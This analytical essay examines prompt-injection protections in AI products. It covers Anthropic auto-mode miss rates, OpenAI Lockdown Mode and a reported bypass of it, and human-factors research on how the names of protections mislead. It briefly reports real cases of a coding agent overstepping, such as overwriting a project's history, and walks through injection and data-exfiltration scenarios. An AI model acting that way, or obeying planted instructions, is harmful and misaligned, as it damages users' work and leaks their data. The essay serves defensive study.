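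However, the scoring also looked for exact matches with that text. If the model had revealed a secret in altered form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. A score of zero was therefore almost guaranteed, and more attacks of the same kind would have lowered the bound without adding much knowledge. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss reworded secrets. The filter is still worth having because it reliably stops exact copies. The lead researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this sort of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

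### One protection, miss rates from 0% to 17%

Anthropic's other tests of auto mode sampled different things and produced quite different rates. In the table, an attack or dangerous action counts as missed if auto mode did not stop it.

| What the test sampled | Size | Missed with auto mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections, Trajectory Labs | 720 runs per model | 0% |
| Browser injections against Opus 5 | 1,290 attempts per configuration | 0% |
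| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks in coding sessions, Apollo Research | Not given | 12%, later 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% |

The zeros and the other rates measure different stages. In the injection tests, an attack has to mislead the model before the classifier has anything to block, and recent Claude models usually resist. The remaining tests started from an action that was already dangerous and measured whether the check would catch it. The lower rates therefore show how often these injections would succeed, while the higher ones show how often auto mode would miss a dangerous action if the agent attempted one.

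Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again on attacks it had withheld. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging because it suggests that Anthropic hadn't just fitted the classifier to the examples.

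The fall from 12% to 7% covers both shared and unseen attacks, so part of the gain comes from attacks Anthropic had studied. If the rate for the unseen set also started at 12%, the reported changes would bring it to nearly 8%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to attacks designed to make the classifier fail and is not a miss rate for everyday use.

The 17% miss rate comes from a post that Anthropic published on 25 March 2026, before the work with Apollo. Anthropic calls it "the honest number". The 52 cases were real actions by Claude that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. The classifier missed about nine of them, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set leaves out any dangerous action that both the employee and the later review missed, and such actions may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

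In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could have caught more of these actions by using only the classifier's quick first stage, which missed 6.6%. But that stage also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system, and people who are constantly interrupted may turn a protection off.

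Even the same model can get a different rate when the same kind of test is run later. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of coding attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without the probes, with successes in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, it reported 2.68%, with successes in 27 of 40. A likely reason is that the September runs included a feature of the released product that hands certain sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, which is much easier to attack. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic doesn't list among the models tested with that feature, scored about 0.3% both times. The explanation is uncertain, because Anthropic found on another benchmark that the handover made no difference to Fable 5.1. If the explanation is right, the September test was closer to what customers use than the July test, which measured only the model.

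The success rate also depends on the task. In July, without safeguards, Mythos 5 had a success rate of 0.45% in coding and 29.7% in the browser test. Somebody who read only the coding result would have had no reason to expect the browser result.

### The comparison with manual approval

Anthropic's best answer to these doubts is to compare auto mode with what users would otherwise do. Few people read every command, though a careful expert who did might well catch more than 83% of an agent's mistakes. Users approve 97% of prompts, and 62% of users have at some point switched approvals off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off.

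To compare human approval with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

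Auto mode also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, and another 800 that they approved. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones it picked. None of this is likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

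Data from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Among the May and June sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would not hold for sessions in general if the system flagged one group more readily than the other.

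Auto mode also lets people leave the agent alone for longer and give it larger tasks, which could cancel out some of the benefit. In the study with paid testers, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so an agent under auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. Ordinary mistakes seem unlikely to increase that much. The margin is less reassuring for injection, because an attacker can look for the commands that auto mode allows and use only those.

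The comparison supports switching auto mode on for someone who would otherwise click "approve" all day, but it doesn't show which jobs are safe to leave unattended. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who actually review each action, and it still recommends that they check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. There may also be better forms of human review than the one in the study. Users reject only 3% of individual approval prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They seem willing to read and object when the question covers the whole job and comes up only occasionally.

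## What people infer from a protection's name, and whether explanations correct it

An administrator who hasn't read a protection's test results judges it by its name, the sentence or two beside the switch, and whatever they happen to see it do. Those cues shape P, the perceived coverage. Researchers have measured how people interpret similar cues in browsers, cars and websites.

### Feeling secure and being secure

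The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) argues in *In Praise of Security Theater* that "security" refers to two things. One is mathematical, based on how likely each risk is and how far a countermeasure reduces it. The other is a feeling, and a person can have either without the other. He uses "security theatre" for measures designed mainly to make people feel more secure.

Schneier had often attacked security theatre as a waste, but in this essay he defends some of it. His main example is a hospital that put radio tags on newborn babies to set off an alarm if anyone carried one out of the ward. A baby's chance of abduction in the United States was about 1 in 375,000, so the tags could prevent very little. But parents worried whenever a doctor took their baby away for a test, and the tags were a cheap way to calm them. Schneier thinks theatre can be worth having when people are more afraid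 than the facts justify, because it brings how safe they feel closer to how safe they are. He still considers it a bad trade-off most of the time, and warns that too much of it makes people feel safer than they are.

Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009) gives a later, stricter definition, quoting Schneier on measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security", such as photo ID checks in office buildings.

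A working prompt injection filter isn't security theatre by the 2009 definition, because it stops some attacks. By the 2007 definition, it is theatre if the vendor built it mainly to reassure customers, which outsiders can rarely know. The 2009 definition fits better if we apply it to each path separately. For example, the lettings agency's filter did nothing on web pages, but the manager felt protected there.

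Schneier's defence of security theatre doesn't apply to the lettings manager, because she was already too confident and more reassurance would make her mistake worse. It might justify reassuring a company that is too nervous about prompt injection to let an assistant summarise the company's own brochures.

Reassurance can also outlast the conditions it was meant for. Schneier on Security's *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* reports an audience member's objection at one of his talks that if the real threat grows, people may still feel reassured and underestimate the danger. The same can happen with a genuine protection when a product gains new paths but its switch stays the same.

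Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, says people's feeling of security comes to match reality when they see enough good and bad outcomes to draw a conclusion and emotion doesn't get in the way. For example, people soon learn whether a new burglar alarm works because they can watch the crime rate. An anti-terrorism system is much harder to judge if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced.

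Prompt injection is closer to the second case. When a filter blocks something, it may show a message or add a log entry. When planted text gets through and an agent leaks data, the log may show only an authorised call, as Anthropic warned. The administrator therefore seldom sees the filter fail.

### What drivers inferred from five names

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested the effect of names alone in a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018 (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver about two systems, chosen at random from five then on sale. They gave each system's name but not the make of car or any description.

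IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports how drivers interpreted the names of five systems that could steer and control speed together but required the driver to keep paying attention. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other four names, which included "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Driving Assistant Plus", the figure was 33% or lower. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

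Each driver heard a random selection of the names, so the gap of at least 15 percentage points comes from the names rather than from differences between the drivers. The word itself may not be the cause, though, because Tesla's system was famous and some drivers would have recognised it and answered from what they had heard. The survey also measured what people thought was safe, not what they did in a car.

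The answers matched the systems' names more closely than their technology. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who let go of the wheel, since it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet drivers were less likely to think hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, which did give that warning. Modest names didn't fully prevent the misunderstanding, as up to a third of drivers thought they could let go with systems called "assist" or "assistant".

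IIHS's president, David Harkey, pointed out that Tesla's manual clearly described a feature that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. But everyone who uses a product learns its name, including people who never read the manual and so can't be corrected by it.

In a second study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. It first gave half of them a short introduction to the dashboard icons that show what the system is doing. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to tell when the lane-keeping feature had become inactive. Many of the trained ones could tell, but often couldn't explain why. Most people in both groups had trouble when the car failed to detect a vehicle ahead that was still out of range.

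That last mistake is the closest to false assurance. The speed control was on and working normally, but the volunteers didn't understand that there was something it couldn't handle. They had an icon that changed when the system detected a vehicle. A typical AI safety switch gives less information, because it stays on whether or not the filter has received any text.

### Whether an explanation corrects the name

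Vendors often answer complaints about a protection's name by pointing to the explanation that comes with it. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested how well such explanations work for private browsing. Private browsing stops a browser from keeping a local record of the pages a person visits, but it does not hide those visits from the websites, the internet provider or an employer who runs the network.

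The researchers recruited 460 Americans online and asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each participant saw one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve were real explanations from the desktop and mobile versions of six browsers, including an older one from Chrome, with the browser's name changed. The other was a deliberately vague control, which included the claim that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe". Participants judged what would happen in 20 situations and could reopen the explanation at any time.

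Fourteen of the situations had a clear right answer in every browser. People who saw the vague control text got an average of 10.4 right, compared with 11.1 for Chrome's current desktop text and 11.3 for its older one. No other text did significantly better than the control, and three of the mobile texts had slightly lower averages, though those differences could easily be due to chance. Chrome's advantage is also a little uncertain, because the researchers compared twelve texts with the control, and for each Chrome text a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

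Many mistakes survived the explanations:

- 56.3% thought Google would not save their searches while they were logged in to a Google account.
- 40.2% thought websites could not estimate their location.
- 37.0% thought an employer could not track their browsing on its own network.
- 27.1% thought private mode gave better protection against viruses.

Some participants inferred their answers from the word "private". One reasoned that websites couldn't see a visitor's network address in private mode because seeing it "would defeat the purpose of privacy". This is a sensible way to guess what a product does when its maker chose the name to describe it. Administrators who read "prompt injection protection" could likewise infer that it covers web pages, because many injections come from them.

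The average scores hide a more encouraging result. Wu and colleagues also reported how many people made each mistake after reading particular texts. The pattern is clear for the belief that an employer could not track private browsing:

| Text shown | Names employers as able to see browsing | Participants who thought employers could not |
|---|---|---|
| Vague control | No | 40.5% |
| Brave, desktop | Yes | 13.5% |
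| Brave, mobile | No | 50.0% |
| Firefox, desktop | Yes | 17.1% |
| Firefox, mobile | No | 45.7% |

Only about 35 people saw each text, so the percentages are rough, but the two texts that named employers had less than half the error rates of the other three. Firefox's desktop text also seems to have helped people understand government tracking, which it didn't mention. It named employers and internet providers and said that private browsing doesn't make people anonymous. Only 8.6% of its readers thought the government couldn't track them, compared with 42.9% for the mobile text, which advertised "tracking protection" and listed no such limits.

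The benefit didn't extend to viruses or location, which none of the twelve browser texts mentioned. Beliefs about those didn't differ significantly from one text to another. An explanation can also create a new mistake. Firefox's desktop text correctly told people that the browser would keep their downloads. Of those who read it, 77.1% were too cautious, wrongly concluding that the files would also stay in the browser's list of downloads, compared with 32.4% of the control group.

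The same text significantly raised people's confidence in their answers, but the improvement in their scores was not statistically significant. More information may therefore make people more confident without making them much better informed.

Participants did best where they could see the result for themselves. About 95% knew that private mode leaves nothing in the history menu. But what people see can also mislead them. One woman tested her theory that private mode stopped Google from remembering a search. When the search didn't reappear as a suggestion, she took this as proof, although Google had probably recorded it. An administrator could make the same mistake by typing a crude injection into the chat window, watching the filter block it, and concluding that emails are safe too.

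These results probably overstate how well the explanations work in everyday use. The researchers asked people to read the text and then questioned them about it, while people opening a private window usually want to get on with something else. On the other hand, 80.4% of the participants already used private browsing on a computer at least occasionally, and changing an old belief with an explanation may be harder than forming a new one. Explanations of AI settings might work better because the settings are newer.

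### Why Google retired the padlock

For years, browsers showed a padlock beside a web address to indicate HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the site. The padlock was accurate, but it applied only to the connection, so a fraudulent shop could display it too.

Google's researchers studied what people took it to mean. von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the US and let them choose several meanings. Seventy per cent chose the correct one, that the connection was secure. But 74% chose "the website is secure" and 51% thought it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% chose the correct meaning and nothing else. That last figure is sometimes quoted as the share who understood the padlock, which is a little harsh, because another 59% knew what it covered and then added things it didn't. For false assurance,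 though, the additions are what matter. (In a British study that Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, describes, only 5% of adults understood the symbol.)

The survey also included an experiment in which everyone saw the same unfamiliar online shop, but the browser displayed the padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% for the settings icon and 50% for no icon.

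The researchers then showed everyone the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon. It confirmed that the connection was secure and gave some technical details. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to order rose from about a fifth to 78%. von Zezschwitz and colleagues see this as a reason to move security information into the panel, where there is room to explain it. A less favourable reading is that accurate information about the connection persuaded people to trust the shop, even though the panel did not address the shop's honesty. Nobody came to harm, because the shop was legitimate and nobody spent real money. The researchers also expect that people think about padlocks less in everyday browsing.

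Google announced in May 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a settings icon. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives the reasons. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, so the padlock was useful information. Ten years later, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The padlock's meaning had not changed, but it no longer helped people tell phishing sites from real ones. Google had already redesigned the icon in 2016 because people misunderstood it, but they continued to misunderstand it.

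There is some evidence that the mistake was harmful. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, which the Google researchers cite, more people clicked on links in phishing emails or typed passwords into phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

Chrome still warns people when a connection is not secure, but treats secure connections as normal. A vendor of AI assistants could copy this by attaching a warning to each data source that the filter doesn't inspect, such as a newly connected mailbox. Administrators would learn more from these warnings than from a switch that always looks the same. But Google could do this without annoying people because unencrypted pages had become rare. In a product where most data sources are uninspected, warnings would be so common that people would soon stop reading them.

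### What a website's seal certified

A protection's name can also mislead because its makers and its users have different harms in mind. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. Edelman judged their trustworthiness using automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. The tests looked for unwanted software, floods of email and links to other bad sites.

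By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. A seal gives a visitor a reason for more trust only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites displayed the TRUSTe seal. Untrustworthy sites were therefore more than twice as likely to display it, and a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dubious sites have the most to gain from a badge of trust, and TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own reports. BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal involved stricter checks, and only 3 of its 287 sites failed the tests, though that is too few to prove that the seal helped.

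TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This doesn't necessarily contradict Edelman, because TRUSTe's privacy programme didn't restrict how much email a site sent or what software it offered. A site could meet every privacy rule and still send its visitors large amounts of junk mail. Edelman assumed, without surveying visitors, that they took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The padlock study makes that assumption plausible.

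Adverse selection has no obvious equivalent in AI settings, because the switch comes with the vendor's product and nobody has to apply for it. But the difference in criteria does have an equivalent. For example, Amazon's prompt attack filter targets what users type, while a customer who reads "prompt attack" may think of hostile web pages.

### How a feeling of control affects what people risk

False assurance does harm if it changes what people do. An administrator who thinks a filter covers everything might connect a mailbox they would otherwise have left out, let an agent send messages without approval, or stop looking for other safeguards. The first two expose the organisation to more attacks, while the third leaves an existing risk in place.

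In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein studied a related effect in privacy. They suspected that control over one part of a risk distracts people from the parts they can't control. For example, people decide what to post online but have little say over what others do with it.

In the first experiment, 132 students filled in a questionnaire for what they believed was a new campus networking site. Half were told that the site would publish their profile. The others were told that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random, which gave them less control over publication but also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. The first group answered 80.8% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 61.5% in the second, even though their answers were more likely to be seen.

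The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff as well as students could read their profiles. When publication was certain, the wider audience made much less difference. The paper reports this smaller effect as barely significant, but its printed test statistic would mean there was no detectable effect, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Either way, the students who felt in control paid less attention to who would be reading.

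The third experiment most resembles a settings page. The researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and drug use, and planned to publish the answers anonymously. Some students read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Others had a box to tick for the whole survey, or a separate box for each question. Although all of them could keep an answer private, in the first group by leaving the question blank, students with one box allowed more sensitive answers to be published than those with none, and students with a box for every question allowed the most. The researchers asked a further group if they could also publish their gender, age and country of birth, which makes an anonymous person much easier to identify, and every student agreed.

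These were students answering surveys on one campus, and a random draw may have put some of them off for reasons unrelated to control. Brandimarte and colleagues also point out that nobody can say how much the students ought to have revealed, so their argument rests on the direction of the change. People reacted to a tick box and ignored an increase in the real risk. A safety switch is like the tick box in that it gives an administrator something definite to do about one part of a problem. It may also draw attention away from the rest, but this has not been tested.

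### Whether people use up the safety they gain

Economists have a more general version of this worry, called risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks and so lose some of the protection. In its best-known statement, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment in American cars by driving less carefully, which had cancelled practically all of the expected reduction in deaths.

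Brandimarte and colleagues treat the effect as established. They write that people who wear seat belts drive more recklessly, and they cite research linking belts to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. They also accept that belts save lives overall, so any added recklessness does not cancel the whole benefit. However, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's study of belt use across the United States, found no significant support for the idea that wearing a belt encourages careless driving. It also found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated.

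It would therefore be a mistake to assume that AI safety settings make people less safe overall. How much compensation it would take depends on how much the setting stops. Suppose that a filter stops a share b of attacks, and that people respond by exposing themselves to k times as many. The number of successful attacks changes by a factor of

k × (1 − b)

and people end up worse off than with no filter if k is greater than 1/(1 − b). For a filter that stops 90% of attacks, exposure would have to grow tenfold. The veterinary practice's filter stopped about 39% after two years of new features, and there an increase of about 63% would be enough. Connecting one busy mailbox could easily do that.

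Compensation is therefore most dangerous with partial protections, whose names are also the most likely to overstate what they cover.

### From browsers and cars to AI settings

None of these studies involved an AI safety setting, and all were done before such settings were common, so applying them to prompt injection filters is an inference. The nearest evidence from an AI product is Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve almost every request. That finding concerns how closely people read those requests, not what they think a protection covers.

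Administrators might do better than the people in these studies because choosing settings is part of their job, they can ask the vendor questions, and some will test the product before they use it. But expertise may not help much. In the private browsing experiment, people with a technical background scored about half a question higher than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 11.5% of participants had such a background, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

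The task is also harder for administrators. Private browsing has done roughly the same thing for years, while an AI assistant can gain a new path whenever somebody connects an account. A driver can at least see the road when the car's system fails to interpret it, but an administrator usually can't see which text reached a filter. The ordinary employees who rely on the setting may never have seen its description.

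Wu and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show administrators the settings page of an imaginary assistant, vary the protection's name and the text beside it, and ask which of ten paths the protection inspects. The answers would measure P directly. Researchers could also ask which accounts the administrators would connect and which actions they would let the assistant take alone, which would show whether a mistaken belief changes what they do.

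## How vendors now state what a protection leaves out

In the private browsing study, people made far fewer mistakes about employers when the text they read named employers. OpenAI is similarly specific about Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the ways a prompt injection can leak data. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists which features the setting restricts, which it doesn't, and how data might still get out.

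### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 13 February, offered the mode only on plans for enterprises, education and health care. In June the company began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. Switching it on changes ChatGPT in several ways:

- Web browsing uses only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds, so results may be stale or missing.
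- Deep research and agent mode, which carry out longer tasks online, stop working.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing window, can't connect to the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, though it can still work on files the user uploads.

Most of these features can send requests outside OpenAI's network, and those requests can carry stolen data. ChatGPT sends no such request when it reads a cached page.

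To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker has to get planted text in front of the model, have the model follow it, and then get the data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode acts only on the last step. The company states that planted text can still appear in a cached page or an uploaded file and change ChatGPT's behaviour or make an answer wrong.

Suppose a solicitor uploads a contract from the other side in a dispute and asks for a summary. The file contains hidden instructions to leave out a penalty clause. Lockdown Mode makes it much harder for those instructions to make the model send the client's details to a stranger, but the summary may still omit the clause.

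Like GitHub's firewall, the mode works the same way however an attacker words the instruction. The drawback is that users get stale search results and cannot use the agent.

OpenAI has admitted Lockdown Mode's limit from the start. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes the February help text, which said that the mode "does not deterministically prevent" injections from reaching the model. The current text omits "deterministically". This is an improvement, because readers could have taken the old wording to mean that the mode stops most injections but can't guarantee to stop them all.

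### What the mode leaves alone

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't change file uploads or memory, so a planted instruction can still arrive in a file, and the mode doesn't stop ChatGPT from remembering it. Users can still share conversations, and OpenAI can still use them for training if the account's settings allow it.

Apps connect ChatGPT to services such as a mailbox. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change something in them, "when those actions conflict with its security protections". Users can't tell from that phrase which actions still run. In workspaces that an employer manages, the mode doesn't automatically disable every app, and the administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow.

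OpenAI advises administrators against using any app they don't trust. It also advises against letting a trusted app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, because a comment on a public page, for example, can leak data. Letting a trusted app read data is less risky in that respect, but it can supply the private data that an attacker wants. OpenAI rates these actions as high or medium risk, and none as low risk.

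As a result, two employees at different companies can both have Lockdown Mode on and be exposed to quite different attacks. They can't learn how their exposure differs from OpenAI's page, because their own administrators chose part of what the mode covers.

OpenAI's rules for conflicting settings are better than some vendors'. If one role gives an employee a capability and a Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies. In Microsoft's Foundry, by contrast, a colleague can remove a check by accident. A similar mistake in OpenAI's settings is more likely to disable a feature, which somebody will notice.

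Someone with a personal account can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. On the web, a label in the message box shows that the mode is on. But someone investigating a leak who checks only the account settings could find Lockdown Mode on, even though it was off in the chat that leaked.

OpenAI names three sources of remaining risk: enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, and newly discovered techniques. An administrator can reduce the first by removing apps. By naming the other two, OpenAI in effect admits that it may not have thought of everything, which is honest but hard to act on.

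In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found a weakness in ChatGPT's web page previews that let chat data out despite Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had fixed it on 18 September. OpenAI's current help page lists exclusions but doesn't mention page previews, so readers can't tell whether the mode is supposed to restrict previews.

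### What "Lockdown" suggests

A user who knows only the name might reasonably expect that nothing can get in or out, and that this applies to everything they do with OpenAI, including Codex. They might also think that a locked-down conversation is private in other ways. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this last mistake, because its FAQ covers whether the mode turns off training.

Nobody appears to have surveyed users about the name, but the news coverage gives a hint of what people take from it:

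- The News International's *OpenAI launches Lockdown Mode to block prompt injection attacks* (2026) promises more in its headline than OpenAI does, although the article underneath correctly describes limits on connections.
- The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* summarises the mode as blocking "all connections to the internet and external services", which overlooks Codex and any apps that an administrator allows.
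- The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* gets it right, and tells readers directly below the headline that the mode can't stop injections from happening.

Both inaccurate versions make the protection sound broader than it is, and they came from journalists whose job was to explain it. Ordinary users will often know less than those journalists. However, three articles are a tiny sample, and headlines have to be short.

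The name "Lockdown" is helpful in that it warns people they will lose something. A person who loses live search and agent mode can tell that the setting is doing something, whereas a background filter may give no sign for months. But this only makes people aware of the features they have lost. Uploading a file works exactly as before, and nothing about the experience suggests that the file can still mislead the model.

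### Whether the default is too weak

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, called the mode "really good" the day after OpenAI extended it to personal accounts. He thinks the only way to deal with the lethal trifecta is to remove one of its three parts, and that the path by which data leaves is the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. He also liked that fixed rules, rather than an AI model, do the blocking.

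He then concluded that if ChatGPT needs Lockdown Mode for this protection, its default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

Willison later added a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, that the mode "is not meant for everyone". Stuckey recommended it for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and thought that for them the protection was worth the lost features. The February announcement had given executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of such people, and said that most users don't need the mode.

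This explains who should use the mode, but doesn't contradict Willison. A default can be weak for everyone and still be right for most people. To take invented figures, suppose one attack in 1,000 gets data out under the default settings. A retired teacher who meets ten attacks a year that could each cost her £100 can expect to lose £1 a year. A finance director who meets 1,000 attacks a year that could each cost £100,000 can expect to lose £100,000. Both have the same protection, but only the director has a good reason to give up live browsing.

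Stuckey's argument is weaker where attackers don't choose their victims. A planted web page can affect anyone whose assistant reads it, and a person with an ordinary job may have connected their assistant to a mailbox full of bank letters. In its June update to the announcement, OpenAI recommended the mode more broadly, to anyone who wants a more cautious ChatGPT while working with sensitive information.

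Willison's inference seems right. OpenAI concedes that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features, and Radware's attack had leaked data from connected accounts before Lockdown Mode existed. But this doesn't establish how often the default fails. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives a figure for ChatGPT with the mode on or off, so users can't tell how much safety they would gain in exchange for the features they would lose.

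His praise for fixed rules also needs qualifying after Check Point's finding, because a fixed rule does not protect a route its designers missed.

### A warning attached to the risky feature

When OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, it also added "Elevated Risk" labels to ChatGPT, its browser Atlas and Codex. The label is an exclamation mark inside a shield. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, it marks features that introduce risks existing safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection.

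For example, a developer can give Codex internet access to look up documentation. The screen for turning this on shows the label and explains what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI also puts the label beside the network access heading in its Codex documentation, and notes there that access is off by default in the Codex app, command-line tool and editor extension.

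OpenAI's label is close to Chrome's approach to insecure pages. The warning appears when people are about to take on a new risk, which is when they can most easily decide against it. They don't have to remember what an older protection covers. They may also be less likely to tire of the label, since OpenAI says it applies it to only a "short list" of features.

The label partly makes up for one of Lockdown Mode's exclusions. A developer who wrongly thinks Lockdown Mode restricts Codex will at least see a warning on the Codex screen. But OpenAI's help page for the labels doesn't mention Lockdown Mode, so the developer might read the warning and assume the mode has already dealt with the problem.

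The label also has a contractual meaning. OpenAI says it offers labelled features as optional early access, not covered by the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. The announcement doesn't mention this, and most people wouldn't guess it from an icon.

OpenAI says it will remove a label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". Its help page says the company "may" remove one when the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither statement specifies a test, a success rate or an outside judge. If the label disappears from Codex's network switch next year, a developer won't be able to tell from its absence whether attacks have become ten times rarer or OpenAI has decided to tolerate the same number. The developer also won't be able to tell a feature that OpenAI has made safer from one it never labelled.

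### Five protections compared

The table compares what five vendors publish about a protection. "Test" means a published result that shows how well the protection works, with the date or version it applies to.

| Protection | Paths covered | Paths excluded | Action | Test | Where the limits appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Lockdown Mode | Listed by feature | Listed on the same page | Disables or limits features; detects nothing | None given | One help page |
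| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | User input and tool responses | Spread over several pages | Annotate or block | None given | Technical documentation |
| AWS, prompt attack filter | Tagged user input, or message text | Spread over several pages | Block, or detect only | None in the setup instructions | Technical documentation |
| ServiceNow, Guardian | "All generative AI applications and features" | Spread over several pages | Log or block; pages disagree on the default | None given | Technical documentation |
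| Anthropic, auto mode | Riskier actions and tool results | File reads and edits in the project folder | Block, then ask the user after repeated blocks | Several, with dates or versions | Company posts and system cards |

OpenAI is the clearest about which paths it excludes and Anthropic about how well its protection works, and a customer needs both kinds of information. A cautious buyer can compare Anthropic's figures, but has to read several long documents to collect the caveats. The flaw in page previews is a good reason for OpenAI to publish a success rate, or at least to describe who tried to get data out and by which routes, even though it might argue that a fixed block needs no success rate because it either works or doesn't.

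Microsoft's description of Prompt Shields names the two points where the checks run but doesn't say what they miss. An administrator who knows a lot about agents will realise that the checks don't cover tasks passed between agents. Others may not, and the private browsing study suggests that people are poor at inferring unstated limits.

In the troubleshooting section further down the same page, Microsoft does advise customers whose shields miss attacks to check that the inspection points match the places where attacks occur. This is the right thing to check, but an administrator is likely to read a troubleshooting section only after noticing a failure, and these failures are hard to notice. Microsoft also suggests considering an exemption for trusted sources to reduce false alarms. Such an exemption removes those sources from the filter's coverage while the setting stays on.

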